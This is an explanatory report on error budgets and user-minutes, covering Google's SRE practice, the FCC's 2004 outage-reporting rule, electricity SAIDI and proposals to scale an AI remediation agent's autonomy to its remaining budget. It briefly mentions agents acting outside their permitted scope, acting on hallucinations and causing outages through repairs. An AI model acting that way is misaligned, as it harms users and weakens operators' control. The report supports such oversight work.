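# Error budgets and user-minutes as measures of operational harm, and as limits on autonomous agents

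## Service levels, error budgets and affected user-minutes

An error budget is the amount of bad service that the operator of an online service agrees to tolerate over a set period. If the operator wants a mail service to work 99.9% of the time, the error budget is the other 0.1%. Failures caused by releasing features, moving data between machines or accidents all count against it. The size of a single failure can be measured in user-minutes. One user-minute is one user affected for one minute, so an outage that affects 1,000 people for ten minutes comes to 10,000 user-minutes.

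Site reliability engineers, the people who keep large online services running, use such measures to decide how much risk is worth taking. For a long time, only people and the fixed scripts they wrote changed live services. Some companies now let AI agents make changes too, to end outages faster than an engineer could. A repair can itself cause an outage, so whoever lets an agent act alone has to decide how much disruption it may cause and what unit to measure that disruption in.

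### Indicators, objectives and budgets

A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measured share of good service. *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of Google's workbook for reliability engineers, recommends calculating it as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. Good events might be web requests that succeed, or requests that the servers answer within a tenth of a second. The SLI ranges from 0%, when nothing works, to 100%, when nothing is broken. Where the operator measures affects which failures are counted. A server's log has no entry for a request that never reached the server. Code running in the user's browser can record that failure, but someone has to build and maintain the code.

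A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for an indicator over a period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. Many people confuse it with a service-level agreement, but an operator can miss an objective without owing anybody money. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines an agreement as a contract with users that sets consequences, often a rebate, for missing the target.

The error budget is 100% minus the objective. If a service with a 99.9% objective receives 3 million requests in four weeks, 3,000 of them may fail, and one outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget. Real services exceed their error budgets, sometimes by a wide margin. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low*, Microsoft reported uptime of 99.526% for the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since that site began keeping records in 2013. That is equivalent to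 about ten hours of total outage, almost five times what a 99.9% objective would allow.

Burn rate is how fast a service uses its error budget. In Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a burn rate of 1 uses up the budget exactly at the end of the period. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the failure rate that the objective allows. With a 99.9% objective, a 1% failure rate is a burn rate of 10, and a 30-day budget lasts three days. If everything fails, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts about 43 minutes. Operators mostly use burn rate to decide when a fault is serious enough to wake somebody.

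On low-traffic services, a single failure can use a large share of the error budget. At ten requests an hour, a 99.9% objective allows seven failures in 30 days, and each one uses 13.9% of the budget.

### Why Google gave up on 100%

The error budget arose from a conflict between software developers and operations staff. Ben Treynor Sloss, who joined Google in 2003 to run a production team of seven engineers and later founded its reliability organisation, describes the conflict in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering. In a traditional software company, developers want to launch features, and operations staff want nothing to break while they are on call. These aims conflict because most outages follow a change. Operations staff therefore require a review before every launch, sometimes with a check for each problem that ever caused an outage.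 Developers respond by making fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "cherrypicks", which avoid the review.

With an error budget, developers and reliability engineers agree on one number in advance instead of arguing about each launch. Product managers set the objective, a monitoring system measures the service, and developers may launch what they like until the budget runs out. In Google's interview *In Conversation*, Treynor Sloss explains that the reliability engineers measure and enforce the budget but do not second-guess the developers, because they know too little about how risky a feature is or how much testing it has had. He had not anticipated that developers would begin to police each other, since one team's sloppy release could use up the budget that another team needed for its own launch a week later.

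All this assumes that some failure is acceptable, and Treynor Sloss argues that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything. His main reason is that users cannot tell a perfect service from one that works 99.999% of the time, because their laptops, home networks, internet providers and power supply fail far more often than the service does. Google's *Embracing Risk* reports that the company measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, a range that includes the 0.1% a 99.9% objective allows.

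Cost is another reason not to aim for 100% reliability. Google says that each further step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. On a service that earns $1 million, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth only $900 in extra revenue. Treynor Sloss attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so an operator who promised 100% could hardly patch or improve anything again. Even exceeding the target has a drawback, because users come to rely on the service they actually get. Google deliberately took Chubby, one of its internal services, offline from time to time because it had become too dependable.

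The comparison with internet providers works well for failures scattered thinly over a month. It works less well when everything fails at once for 43 minutes, which is also 0.1% of a month, because nobody would mistake that for a bad home connection. Treynor Sloss exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from his argument. The argument also does not establish 99.9% or any other particular target. He calls that choice a product question, which depends on what users will be happy with and what alternatives they have.

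### Minutes, requests and user-minutes

If a service has one million users who are always active, perfect service over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, would be 43.2 billion user-minutes. An objective of 99.9% leaves an error budget of a thousandth of that, 43.2 million user-minutes, which is the same as 43.2 minutes of total outage.

If a fault affects 5% of users for 20 minutes, it uses 50,000 × 20 = 1 million user-minutes, or 2.3% of the budget. During the fault, 5% of user-minutes are bad and the objective allows 0.1%, so the burn rate is 5 / 0.1 = 50. At that rate, the whole budget would run out in 14.4 hours.

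The figure of 2.3% depends on counting in user-minutes. Many operators count minutes of downtime instead, which is easier to explain to customers. For example, a 99.99% target allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year. Google Cloud's *Cloud Spanner Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, the contract for one of its databases, defines uptime as the minutes in a month minus the minutes of downtime, divided by the minutes in the month. But a large service is almost never wholly up or wholly down, so the operator has to choose a threshold for downtime. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) cites the contract for G Suite, Google's office software, which set the threshold at a user error rate above 5%. Under that rule, an error rate of 5.1% counts the same as one of 99%. The example fault, at exactly 5%, would use none of the budget, but a slightly wider fault would use the full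 20 minutes, or 46% of the budget.

Counting failed requests avoids having to classify a whole service as up or down. Google prefers this method for its own services because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a 99.99% target may fail 250 of them. But Hauer and colleagues report that the most active G Suite users are 1,000 times as active as the least active, so the count mostly reflects what happens to heavy users. During an outage, some people also stop sending requests, which makes the outage look small, while software that retries automatically can make it look very large.

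User-minutes account for time and give each affected person the same weight. Microsoft (2025) uses them in the service-level agreement for its online services. For Dynamics 365 Business Central, a business-management product, Microsoft calculates downtime by multiplying the length of each incident in minutes by the number of users affected and adding the results. It then compares this sum with the total user-minutes in the month. Google also lists "good user minutes" as an indicator an operator might choose.

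The table compares the three counts for several 20-minute events. Activity now varies, with an assumed one million people active at peak and 100,000 at night, each normally sending one request a minute. The downtime column follows the G Suite rule.

| 20-minute event | Minutes of downtime | Failed requests | User-minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total outage at peak | 20 | 20 million | 20 million |
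| Total outage at night | 20 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 5% of users at peak | 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 5% at peak, users give up after two minutes | 0 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5% at peak, software retries every ten seconds | 0 | 6 million | 1 million |

The night outage has as many minutes of downtime as the peak outage, but its values in the other two columns are a tenth as large. An agent whose limit is set in downtime minutes would therefore have no reason to delay a risky restart from noon until 3 a.m.

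User-minutes give that reason only if the operator counts the people who were using the service. An operator who counts every account holder, including those asleep, gets the same total at both hours. The operator therefore has to work out who was active. Hauer and colleagues do this with a measure they call user-uptime, which uses each user's own requests to infer how long the service was working or failing for that user.

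### What a remediation agent does

A remediation agent is an AI agent that changes live systems to end or prevent an incident. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, the remediation agent that Google runs. When it receives an alert, it pursues several lines of investigation in parallel, identifies a probable cause and selects a repair. It then waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if the incident continues. For critical operations, an engineer must approve the repair first, but the agent acts alone in minor incidents. It has run on thousands of incidents.

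The repairs are mostly ordinary. An agent can restart a program to clear a bad state from its memory, drain broken machines by routing traffic away from them, scale a service by adding capacity, or change the configuration, which includes rolling back to an earlier version of the software.

Each of these can hurt users, most obviously when the agent has misread the situation. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the examples of a restart that corrupts work in progress and a rollback on a healthy machine that cuts capacity just as demand spikes. The damage can also spread beyond where the agent acted. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out that restarts, traffic shifts and rollbacks can involve several components, and that their safety depends on how those components copy data and coordinate.

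A fix can cause harm even when the diagnosis is correct. Draining traffic from a broken group of machines sends it elsewhere, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that the same drain can be low-risk on a normal day and high-risk during a regional peak. A rollback that removes a faulty change may also remove security patches that engineers have added since. Microsoft's agreement generally excludes from its uptime calculation any downtime from restarts, failovers (switches to a standby system) and scaling that customers start themselves, which implies that these routine operations can interrupt service.

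Suppose the million users in the example are spread evenly over 100 servers, and all the servers have a slow memory leak that only a restart will clear. The agent restarts them one after another, and each restart cuts off 10,000 people for one minute. By the end the repair has cost 1 million user-minutes, exactly as much as the 20-minute fault described earlier. It may still be the right decision, if the leak would have done worse. (A better design would move people to another server before each restart, and the cost would fall towards zero.)

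The same thing happened at full scale in Google's outage of 12 June 2025, when human engineers applied the right fix but the recovery prolonged the outage. A flaw in Service Control, a component that many of Google's cloud services depend on, had made it crash. According to Cyber Security News, the engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and within 40 had deployed a switch that disabled the faulty code. Most regions recovered within two hours. In one large region, us-central1, the Service Control tasks all restarted together and overwhelmed the database they relied on, because they had no randomised delay to spread out their requests, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reposted on its status page. Full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

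An operator who wants to let an agent act alone therefore needs a limit that applies to good repairs as well as bad ones, and the error budget is already measured in a suitable unit. The limit on the disruption from any one action could be a fixed share of the budget. In the example, 1% of the budget would be 432,000 user-minutes, enough to cut off 5% of users for a little under nine minutes or all users for 26 seconds. It would not cover restarting all 100 servers if that counted as one action.

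## The case for measuring disruption as users multiplied by minutes

Telephone regulators and electricity companies measured outages by multiplying people by minutes long before anyone considered using that measure to limit AI agents. They needed one number to rank a short failure for many people against a long failure for a few. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publicly debated how to make this comparison in 2004, when it rewrote its rule on which outages telephone companies must report.

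### How the FCC came to count user-minutes

Telephone outages had been getting worse for three years when service failed on the East and West coasts at once on 26 June 1991. In 1992, the FCC began to require companies to report large outages and explain their causes. Industry engineers studied the reports and wrote recommendations. One team studied cable failures and added 29 recommended practices to the 26 that already existed. Because the engineers worked from these reports, the reporting threshold also determined which failures the industry learned from.

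By 2004, a company had to report an outage if at least 30,000 customers lost service for at least 30 minutes. The FCC's *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004), which proposed the new rule, identifies two faults in that test. First, companies took the word "customers" literally and counted a business with tens of thousands of telephone lines as a single customer, so General Motors could have lost service on every telephone it had without anyone filing a report. Second, an outage had to meet both conditions, so no report was due if 29,999 customers went without service "for decades".

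Most telephone switches fell into that second gap. The FCC (2004) counted 30,191 switches in the United States, and only 14.9% of them had 30,000 or more telephone numbers. If one of the smaller switches failed, its owner did not have to report the failure, however long the repair took.

Under the test the FCC adopted in August 2004, a company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (FCC, *Disruptions to Communications*, 2004). The 900,000 figure is the old rule's threshold of 30,000 users multiplied by its 30 minutes. A 30-minute outage must therefore still potentially affect 30,000 people to be reportable, but the threshold falls to 15,000 people for a one-hour outage and 2,500 for a six-hour outage. An outage at a small-town switch with 5,000 numbers, which could never have triggered a report under the old rule, does so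 after three hours under the new one.

User-minutes are attractive mainly because they set an exchange rate between people and time. A disruption that affects half as many people for twice as long has the same total. Separate thresholds for people and time don't show how much extra time makes up for fewer people.

The FCC also wanted a measure that would work on any network. The old rule covered wired telephones, and the new one added wireless and satellite companies. A switch, a cell tower and a satellite work very differently, but each has users and can be out of service for some number of minutes. Some commenters supported the proposal because it would let the FCC compare competing technologies without favouring any.

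Other commenters objected that companies could not count users. A telephone company knows how many lines it sells to General Motors but cannot tell how many people work in the building. The FCC solved this by defining each working telephone number on a telephone network as a user. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Outage reporting requirements*, a wireless company multiplies the number of cell sites that failed by its average number of users per site. Both counts are rough. Someone with two lines counts twice, and a family that shares one line counts once. But companies can calculate these numbers within the two hours that most of them have to notify the FCC, and they all use the same method.

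### The thresholds the FCC turned down

AT&T wanted to keep the old test because it thought the new one would add costs without any material benefit. A trade association complained that large urban companies would have to report the loss of as few as 4,000 lines in an outage of average length. The FCC expected only a few more reports than the 200 or so it already received each year.

The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an industry standards body, proposed that companies report outages of at least 30 minutes that affected 30,000 users or more, and outages of at least six hours that affected fewer. This would have covered long outages affecting 29,999 customers, but an outage affecting a few dozen people would also have become reportable as soon as it reached six hours.

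The staff of the Kansas Corporation Commission, a state regulator, accepted user-minutes but wanted a threshold of 150,000 so that more rural outages would be reported. With that threshold, the owner of the 5,000-number switch would have had to report after 30 minutes instead of three hours. The FCC replied that its own threshold could lead to more rural outages being reported than before, and that these outages matter because people in remote places have few other ways to reach help. This is a good reason to report rural outages, but it does not explain why three hours is soon enough.

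The table shows how the four tests apply to invented outages, assuming that each user is one customer and that the Kansas version would have kept the 30-minute minimum.

| Outage | User-minutes | Old test | ATIS: two tiers | Kansas: 150,000 | Adopted: 900,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million users, 10 minutes | 100 million | No | No | No | No |
| 30,000 users, 30 minutes | 900,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
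| 20,000 users, 5 hours | 6 million | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 users, 1 hour | 300,000 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 1,000 users, 15 hours | 900,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100 users, 6 hours | 36,000 | No | Yes | No | No |

The two-tier test catches the smallest outage in the table but misses one more than 160 times as large. Neither user-minutes test does this, but all four tests miss the outage in the first row. If ten million people lose their telephones for ten minutes, nobody has to report it, even though the total is 111 times the FCC's threshold in user-minutes. A company must, however, report an outage that affects 1,000 people for 15 hours, or one person for 625 days.

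The 30-minute minimum excluded the outage in the first row, which user-minutes alone would have ranked far ahead of the others. The FCC kept the minimum because it thought the old pair of conditions had generally worked well. A regulator looking for lessons in large failures can perhaps ignore brief ones, but an operator who wants to limit an agent has to count them, because many of the agent's actions interrupt service for only a minute or two. In the earlier example, 100 one-minute restarts added up to 1 million user-minutes, none of which would count under a limit with the FCC's minimum.

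### Blocked calls, and who counts as a user

Several companies proposed counting blocked calls instead, meaning calls that people tried to make and could not. The threshold would have been 90,000 blocked calls or, for a company without a live count, 30,000 lost calls estimated from past traffic. Counting blocked calls is the telephone equivalent of counting failed requests, and it has the advantage of recording what people tried to do.

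The FCC accepted that a live count might be a good measure of how many people are using a network at a given moment, but rejected the idea because such a count leaves out everyone else. During an outage at 3 a.m., few calls fail because few people are calling, but if an earthquake struck, everybody would need the telephone at once. The order came three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the FCC cited as a reason to count everyone who might need to call. A live count can also be impractical, because an outage can prevent the company from finding out who tried to call.

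The FCC's total therefore includes people who are asleep, so it would give an agent no reason to delay a risky restart until night. A slide in USENIX's *Failure Data* raises this objection by asking "what if 2 AM vs. 2 PM?" Counting sleepers makes sense for telephones, because someone whose house catches fire at night needs a working line immediately. The case is much weaker for an office-software service that few people need in the middle of the night, so its operator has more reason to count only the people who were active.

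### Emergency calls, airports and the rule in force

The FCC did not base every reporting rule on user-minutes. If the equipment that routes 911 emergency calls cannot process them for 30 minutes, the company must report the failure, however many users it affects. Other 911 failures, such as losing the data that show where a caller is, become reportable only at 900,000 user-minutes.

Airports have their own triggers, which do not involve user-minutes. They include the loss of half an airport's air traffic control links, the loss of its radar, and any outage there that the company knows has attracted media attention. The FCC first proposed to cover all of the country's more than 19,000 airports, most of them closed to the general public, but settled on 806.

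These exceptions are a useful precedent for limiting agents. The loss of an airport's radar affects very few telephone numbers, so it would count as trivial under any threshold in user-minutes. An operator could likewise set most of an agent's limits in user-minutes and write separate rules for the few systems where the number of users is a poor guide to the danger.

In August 2026, the threshold was still 900,000 user-minutes and a duration of 30 minutes, according to the eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, the US government's continuously updated text of the rule. The list of airports has narrowed to "primary" ones, which in 2004 meant those with more than 10,000 departing passengers a year. In 2024, the FCC added the 988 suicide and crisis line, with the usual threshold of 900,000 user-minutes. For fibre-optic links, the rule multiplies minutes by circuits instead of people, and a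 company must report the loss of 667 circuit-minutes on links of a standard capacity.

The rule still uses blocked calls to measure outages of tandem switches, which connect other switches to each other, and of the signalling networks that set up calls. For both, the threshold is the 90,000 blocked calls that the companies had wanted for everything. This equipment has no subscribers of its own, so there is no obvious number of users to multiply by. Cloud services have similar components, such as Service Control, which failed in Google's outage of June 2025. To measure a restart of such a component in user-minutes, an operator has to add up the users of everything that relies on it.

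Companies that file daily disaster reports during a major disaster stop filing ordinary outage reports. The FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026) simplifies the disaster reports. Among other changes, the FCC dropped a form on call blocking in long-distance networks, agreeing with a trade association that the form "has not proven useful for disaster response". The FCC still asks how many cable telephone subscribers have lost service.

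### The electricity industry's version

Electricity companies calculate the same product and then divide it by the number of customers. For each interruption, a company multiplies the customers who lost power by the minutes they were without it. The total for the year is its customer-minutes of interruption. Dividing that by all the customers it serves gives the system average interruption duration index, or SAIDI:

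SAIDI = sum of (customers interrupted × minutes) / customers served

Suppose a power company serves 100,000 customers. In one year, a storm cuts off 20,000 of them for 90 minutes, and a broken transformer cuts off 500 for ten hours. The storm accounts for 1.8 million customer-minutes and the transformer for 300,000. Dividing the total of 2.1 million by the 100,000 customers gives a SAIDI of 21 minutes, the average time without power per customer.

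The division makes companies of different sizes comparable, because a yearly total of 2.1 million customer-minutes would be bad for a small town but very good for New York. It also gives the public a number they can picture. The US Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) puts the average for American customers in 2024 at about 11 hours, the highest in ten years. That is 0.125% of the year, so the average customer had power 99.87% of the time, which would just miss a 99.9% objective.

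SAIDI measures the same quantity as the bad minute, a unit some reliability engineers use for online services. One bad minute equals one minute of total outage, so an operator counts bad minutes by multiplying the minutes of disruption by the share of users affected. The storm lasted 90 minutes and hit 20% of customers, so it caused 18 bad minutes and added 18 minutes to SAIDI. A monthly error budget of 43.2 minutes could serve as a SAIDI target without conversion.

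The electricity version still has the fault that the FCC removed in 2004. It normally treats each metered account as one customer, so a hospital counts the same as a flat.

### What changes when outages are weighted

Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested how much difference multiplying users by minutes makes. In *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997), he sorted 303 outages by cause, using reports that telephone companies had filed with the FCC between April 1992 and March 1994, and compared the number of outages from each cause with the customer-minutes lost to it.

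| Cause | Outages | Share of outages | Customer-minutes (millions) | Share of customer-minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 25% | 2,349 | 14% |
| Errors by other people | 73 | 24% | 2,416 | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 19% | 1,211 | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 14% | 356 | 2% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 11% | 3,124 | 18% |
| Overloads | 18 | 6% | 7,527 | 44% |
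| Vandalism | 3 | 1% | 111 | 1% |

Overloads ranked second to last among causes by number of outages but first by customer-minutes, with more than twice the total of any other cause. The average overload lasted almost 19 hours and accounted for about 50 times as many customer-minutes as the average software failure. Software failures were more than twice as common as overloads but lasted two hours on average. Two natural disasters accounted for nearly as many customer-minutes as all 100 hardware and software failures combined.

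Ranking causes by duration alone would not have worked either. Vandalism caused the third-longest outages on average, but there were only three, and they accounted for the fewest customer-minutes of any cause. Errors by company staff caused some of the shortest outages but accounted for 21 times as many customer-minutes as vandalism. The calculation also has to multiply customers by minutes for each outage before adding the results. Multiplying the number of overloads by their average length and average number of customers gives a total about a quarter too low, because the longest overloads tended to affect the most customers.

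Kuhn points out that an overload prevents new calls but does not cut off calls in progress, yet the companies reported every customer the overloaded equipment served. The 44% figure for overloads is therefore too high, though overloads would still rank first if they had affected only half the reported customers. The data also leave out outages affecting fewer than 30,000 customers, which might have a different mix of causes.

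A high total does not always mean the cause is worth fixing. Telephone companies could have prevented most overloads by building larger networks, and Kuhn describes their decision not to as a trade-off between reliability and cost. One industry objective for local networks at the time was 99.93%, which left room for some overloads, much as an error budget does today.

The maintenance figures are more worrying for anyone who plans to let an agent repair things, because remediation agents do the same kind of work. Company staff caused almost seven times as many customer-minutes of disruption as faulty software did. Eight outages that followed software maintenance or upgrades, a category that includes badly installed patches and configuration changes, caused 871 million customer-minutes of disruption, more than twice as many as all 44 software failures combined.

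### Google's risk catalogue

Kuhn's outages had already happened, but an operator who wants to limit an agent has to compare failures that may never happen. Google's customer reliability engineers faced a similar problem. When they review the applications of companies that use Google's cloud, they might identify five to 50 risks, and the companies have time to deal with only some of them.

In *Know thy enemy*, Brown describes the team's first attempt to rank these risks, which used a matrix of likelihood (frequent, common or rare) against impact (catastrophic, damaging or minimal). Customers found the matrix easy to understand, but it did not produce a ranking. Most risks ended up in the same "common, damaging" cell. A risk's position also depended on the service's objective, since losing traffic for a few minutes at each release is catastrophic with a 99.99% objective and much less serious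 with a 99% one. And nobody could say whether a rare catastrophe should come before a frequent nuisance.

The team replaced the matrix with an expected loss in bad minutes per year:

(time to detect + time to repair) × (365.25 / days between failures) × share of users affected

The first part is how many minutes each failure lasts, from its start until somebody has fixed it. The second is how many times a year it happens. Multiplying by the share of users turns the result into bad minutes, and multiplying again by the number of users would give user-minutes. In slides for a talk on the method, Brown (2018) applies the formula to a set of example risks, including these four:

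| Risk | Minutes to detect | Minutes to repair | Days between failures | Share of users | Bad minutes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overload slows 15% of requests at each day's peak | 0 | 60 | 1 | 15% | 3,287 |
| Physical failure of the hosting site | 5 | 720 | 1,095 | 100% | 242 |
| New release breaks an uncommon type of request | 1,440 | 30 | 90 | 2% | 119 |
| Restarts drop requests in progress | 0 | 1 | 7 | 100% | 52 |

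The overload causes 60 × 365.25 × 0.15 = 3,287 bad minutes a year. A year has 525,960 minutes, so a 99.9% objective leaves a budget of 526. An hour of slowness a day for 15% of requests uses more than six times that budget, even though it may not feel like an outage. The service would reach only about 99.4% even if nothing else went wrong. The risk matrix also had a daily overload in its worst cell, as both frequent and catastrophic. But it could not show that the overload causes nearly 14 times as many bad minutes as the next risk on the list, or that no amount of work on the other risks would bring the service within its objective.

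Overloads also came first in Kuhn's data, but those were rare and enormous, while Brown's is mild and happens every day. Counting incidents would have missed Kuhn's overloads, and looking only for the worst single incidents would have missed Brown's. Multiplying users by minutes puts overload at the top of both lists, though Brown's figures are illustrative and Kuhn's are from records.

Brown's team treats a risk as unacceptable if its expected loss exceeds a set share of the yearly budget, typically 25%. With a 99.9% objective, that share is 131 bad minutes, and the overload and the hosting failure both exceed it. Smaller risks may be acceptable if their total fits within the budget, which the engineers can check by adding up the minutes; the cells of a risk matrix can't be added this way. Without the overload, the three other risks in the table and a fifth one, an accidentally deleted database,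 still add up to 534 bad minutes, slightly more than the whole budget. If the operator also deals with the hosting failure, the total falls to 292, which leaves 234 for surprises.

The 25% is a convention that Brown does not derive from anything. It also applies to a yearly average, which can hide the size of a single event. The hosting failure averages 242 bad minutes a year because it happens only once in three years, but each occurrence causes 725 bad minutes, well over a full year's budget. A limit on what an agent may do in one action has to apply to the 725, because an agent that causes such a failure causes all of those minutes at once.

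Brown advises customers to use the list to compare risks and to consider the cost of each fix before assigning work. The results are only as accurate as the estimates behind them, but the breakdown can help customers decide where to start. The faulty release accounts for 119 bad minutes mainly because nobody notices it for a day, and better monitoring would remove most of those minutes without making releases safer.

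The restart row most closely matches what a remediation agent does. One restart a week that interrupts everybody for a minute adds up to 52 bad minutes a year, which is a tenth of the budget at 99.9% and well under the 25% line. At 99.99%, the same restarts use 99% of the year's 52.6 bad minutes. To get back under the line, the operator would have to restart no more than about once every four weeks, or let each server finish its current requests before it goes down.

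## The case for letting the remaining budget decide how freely an agent acts

A restart that interrupts every user for one minute uses 2.3% of a month's error budget under a 99.9% availability target. The same restart is well within the budget when 90% remains but exceeds it when only 2% remains. Some engineers therefore want an agent's freedom to depend on how much of the budget is left. The agent would act alone while plenty remains, and more of its actions would need a person's approval as the budget runs out.

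The operator has already agreed on the budget, so nobody has to invent a new limit for agents. The limit also adjusts itself, because an agent that causes outages uses up the budget and loses freedom. Software developers at Google work under a rule like this, though it has more exceptions than most versions written for agents.

### What Google freezes

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a policy for an invented mobile game whose developers release new server software every day. While the game meets its objective, releases go ahead as usual. If it has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes, including changes to data, until the game is back within its objective. The only exemptions are security fixes and fixes for "P0" problems, Google's label for bugs so serious that everybody drops other work to fix them.

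The freeze applies no matter what used up the budget. The cause only affects what the developers do during it. They must work on reliability if a bug in their own code was to blame, but they may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network problem. The freeze is meant to protect customers from repeated failures, and Thurgood stresses that it is not a punishment. It also gives the team permission to put reliability first for a while.

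Even when budget remains, if a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must hold a postmortem (a review of what went wrong) and assign at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. The invented game may fail 1,000 of its 1 million requests in four weeks, so an incident with more than 200 failures triggers this rule. For the service in the earlier examples, with a million users who are always active, the threshold is about 8 million user-minutes, or eight minutes of total outage.

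Thurgood also requires a team to plan top-priority work for the next quarter if one class of outage uses more than the same 20% of a quarter's budget. This rule would catch an agent whose repairs each do little harm but happen often. Restarting all 100 servers in the earlier example used 1 million user-minutes, about 2.5% of a four-week budget. An agent that did this three times a week would never trigger a postmortem, but its restarts would use about 30% of the budget over a quarter.

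### Where the threshold of 14.4 comes from

A four-week total is a slow signal. To catch a failure while it is happening, operators watch the burn rate. Google recommends waking an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so a service that used its budget evenly would use 1/720 of it each hour. Using 2% in an hour is 0.02 × 720 = 14.4 times as fast, so the alert fires at a burn rate of 14.4. The general formula is:

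burn rate = share of budget used × length of the period / length of the window

| Budget used | Window | Burn rate | Failure rate with a 99.9% objective | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | Wake an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | Wake an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | Open a ticket |

The earlier fault that affected 5% of users had a burn rate of 50. Its average burn rate over the past hour would reach 14.4 after about 17 minutes, when it would have used 2% of the budget. A total outage would reach that average in 52 seconds. Google also requires the burn rate over the last five minutes to exceed 14.4, so that the alert stops soon after the fault does.

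These thresholds do not suit every objective. With a 90% objective, even total failure is a burn rate of only 10, so the 14.4 alert could never fire. With a 99.999% objective, a total outage uses the whole month's budget in 26 seconds, which is shorter than the interval between readings in many monitoring systems. An agent on such a service could go from full freedom to none between two readings.

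### An outage that used 70% of the budget

Google's engineers do not always freeze releases when the error budget runs out. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) works through several hypothetical outages under the policy of one of Google's reliability teams. The service has a 99.9% objective, and routine errors already use half its budget. Another team then releases a faulty version of a component the service depends on, and half of all requests fail for an hour.

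Failing half the requests for 60 minutes counts as 30 bad minutes. The monthly budget is 43.2, so this outage uses about 70% of it, and the outage and routine errors together exceed it. But the other team has found the faulty change and reversed it. Releases continue if the reliability engineers judge that such a failure is rare enough. Tipton and Bramley say this is deliberate, because the policy favours development speed.

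If the same outage has no known cause, engineers and developers investigate for a week, and then feature releases stop until someone finds the cause or the outage is more than 30 days old. If the failures exhaust a 90-day budget and the cause is still unknown, the engineers ask the company's executives for more developers.

Thurgood's policy has no exception for a known cause, so the service would stay frozen for about four weeks, until the outage dropped out of the window. An agent whose freedom depended only on the remaining budget would also need approval for a month of routine work because of another team's mistake, even though everybody understood the mistake and it had already been corrected. Neither policy comes with data on whether freezes reduce outages, so they are better evidence of how careful operators write such rules than of how well the rules work.

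### Budgets for an agent's decisions

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, avoid blaming an agent for other teams' mistakes by giving it a budget of its own. Their framework is a proposal for governing AI agents in large companies, and its budget counts decisions:

B = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

If the operator expects 99% of an agent's decisions to be good and the agent makes 10,000 of them, 100 may be bad. Bad decisions include actions based on hallucinations, actions outside the agent's permitted scope, breaches of policy and cost overruns, as well as ordinary failures. The agent's autonomy at any time, a(t), then depends on how much of the budget remains:

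a(t) = g(B remaining at time t)

Here g is any function that never falls as the remaining budget rises. Telukunta and colleagues would widen the agent's scope while plenty of budget remains, require more human review as the budget shrinks, and stop all widening once the budget is gone. They want autonomy to depend on an agent's measured record instead of an approval memo.

A function that gives the agent the same freedom at every budget level would satisfy the equation, because it never falls, but the budget would not limit the agent. The operator still has to decide which actions need approval when half the budget is left and which need it when none is left.

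Telukunta and colleagues have not tested the idea either. Their classifications of 62 documented agent failures, the features of 22 tools and public accounts of 35 company deployments do not show whether tying autonomy to a budget reduces harm. They placed all 35 deployments at the lowest of their five maturity levels, while budget-controlled autonomy is a feature of the highest level. This is only weak evidence that companies do not use it, because they scored anything as missing if the company had not described it publicly.

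Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, an open-source package in public preview, implements similar ideas. The operator sets objectives for the agent's behaviour, such as completing 99.5% of tasks correctly, choosing the right tool 99.9% of the time or spending less than $0.50 per task on average. The package rates the agent as healthy, warning, critical or exhausted. By default, it gives a warning at a burn rate of 2 and a critical alert at 10.

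The operator also chooses what happens when the budget runs out. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, lists four options: send an alert, stop deploying new agents, slow the agent down, or open its circuit breaker, which cuts the agent off until a person resets it. The default is an alert, which by itself leaves the agent as free as before. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a Microsoft blog post by mosiddi, describes a stricter response. When more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the system restricts what the agent can do until it recovers.

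The draft specification also contains arithmetic errors. In one example, an agent with a 99.5% target completes nine tasks and fails one. The budget is treated as exhausted because the calculation compares the number of failures, 1, with the share of tasks allowed to fail, 0.005. By that method, one failure in a million tasks would exhaust the budget, although a 99.5% target allows 5,000. An operator who used this method and chose the circuit breaker would cut an agent off at its first mistake. In another example, five of 100 events fail, which by Google's definition is a burn rate of 5% / 0.5% = 10. The draft's figure is about 25.9 million because it first divides the budget by the number of seconds in 30 days.

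### When a typo costs as much as an outage

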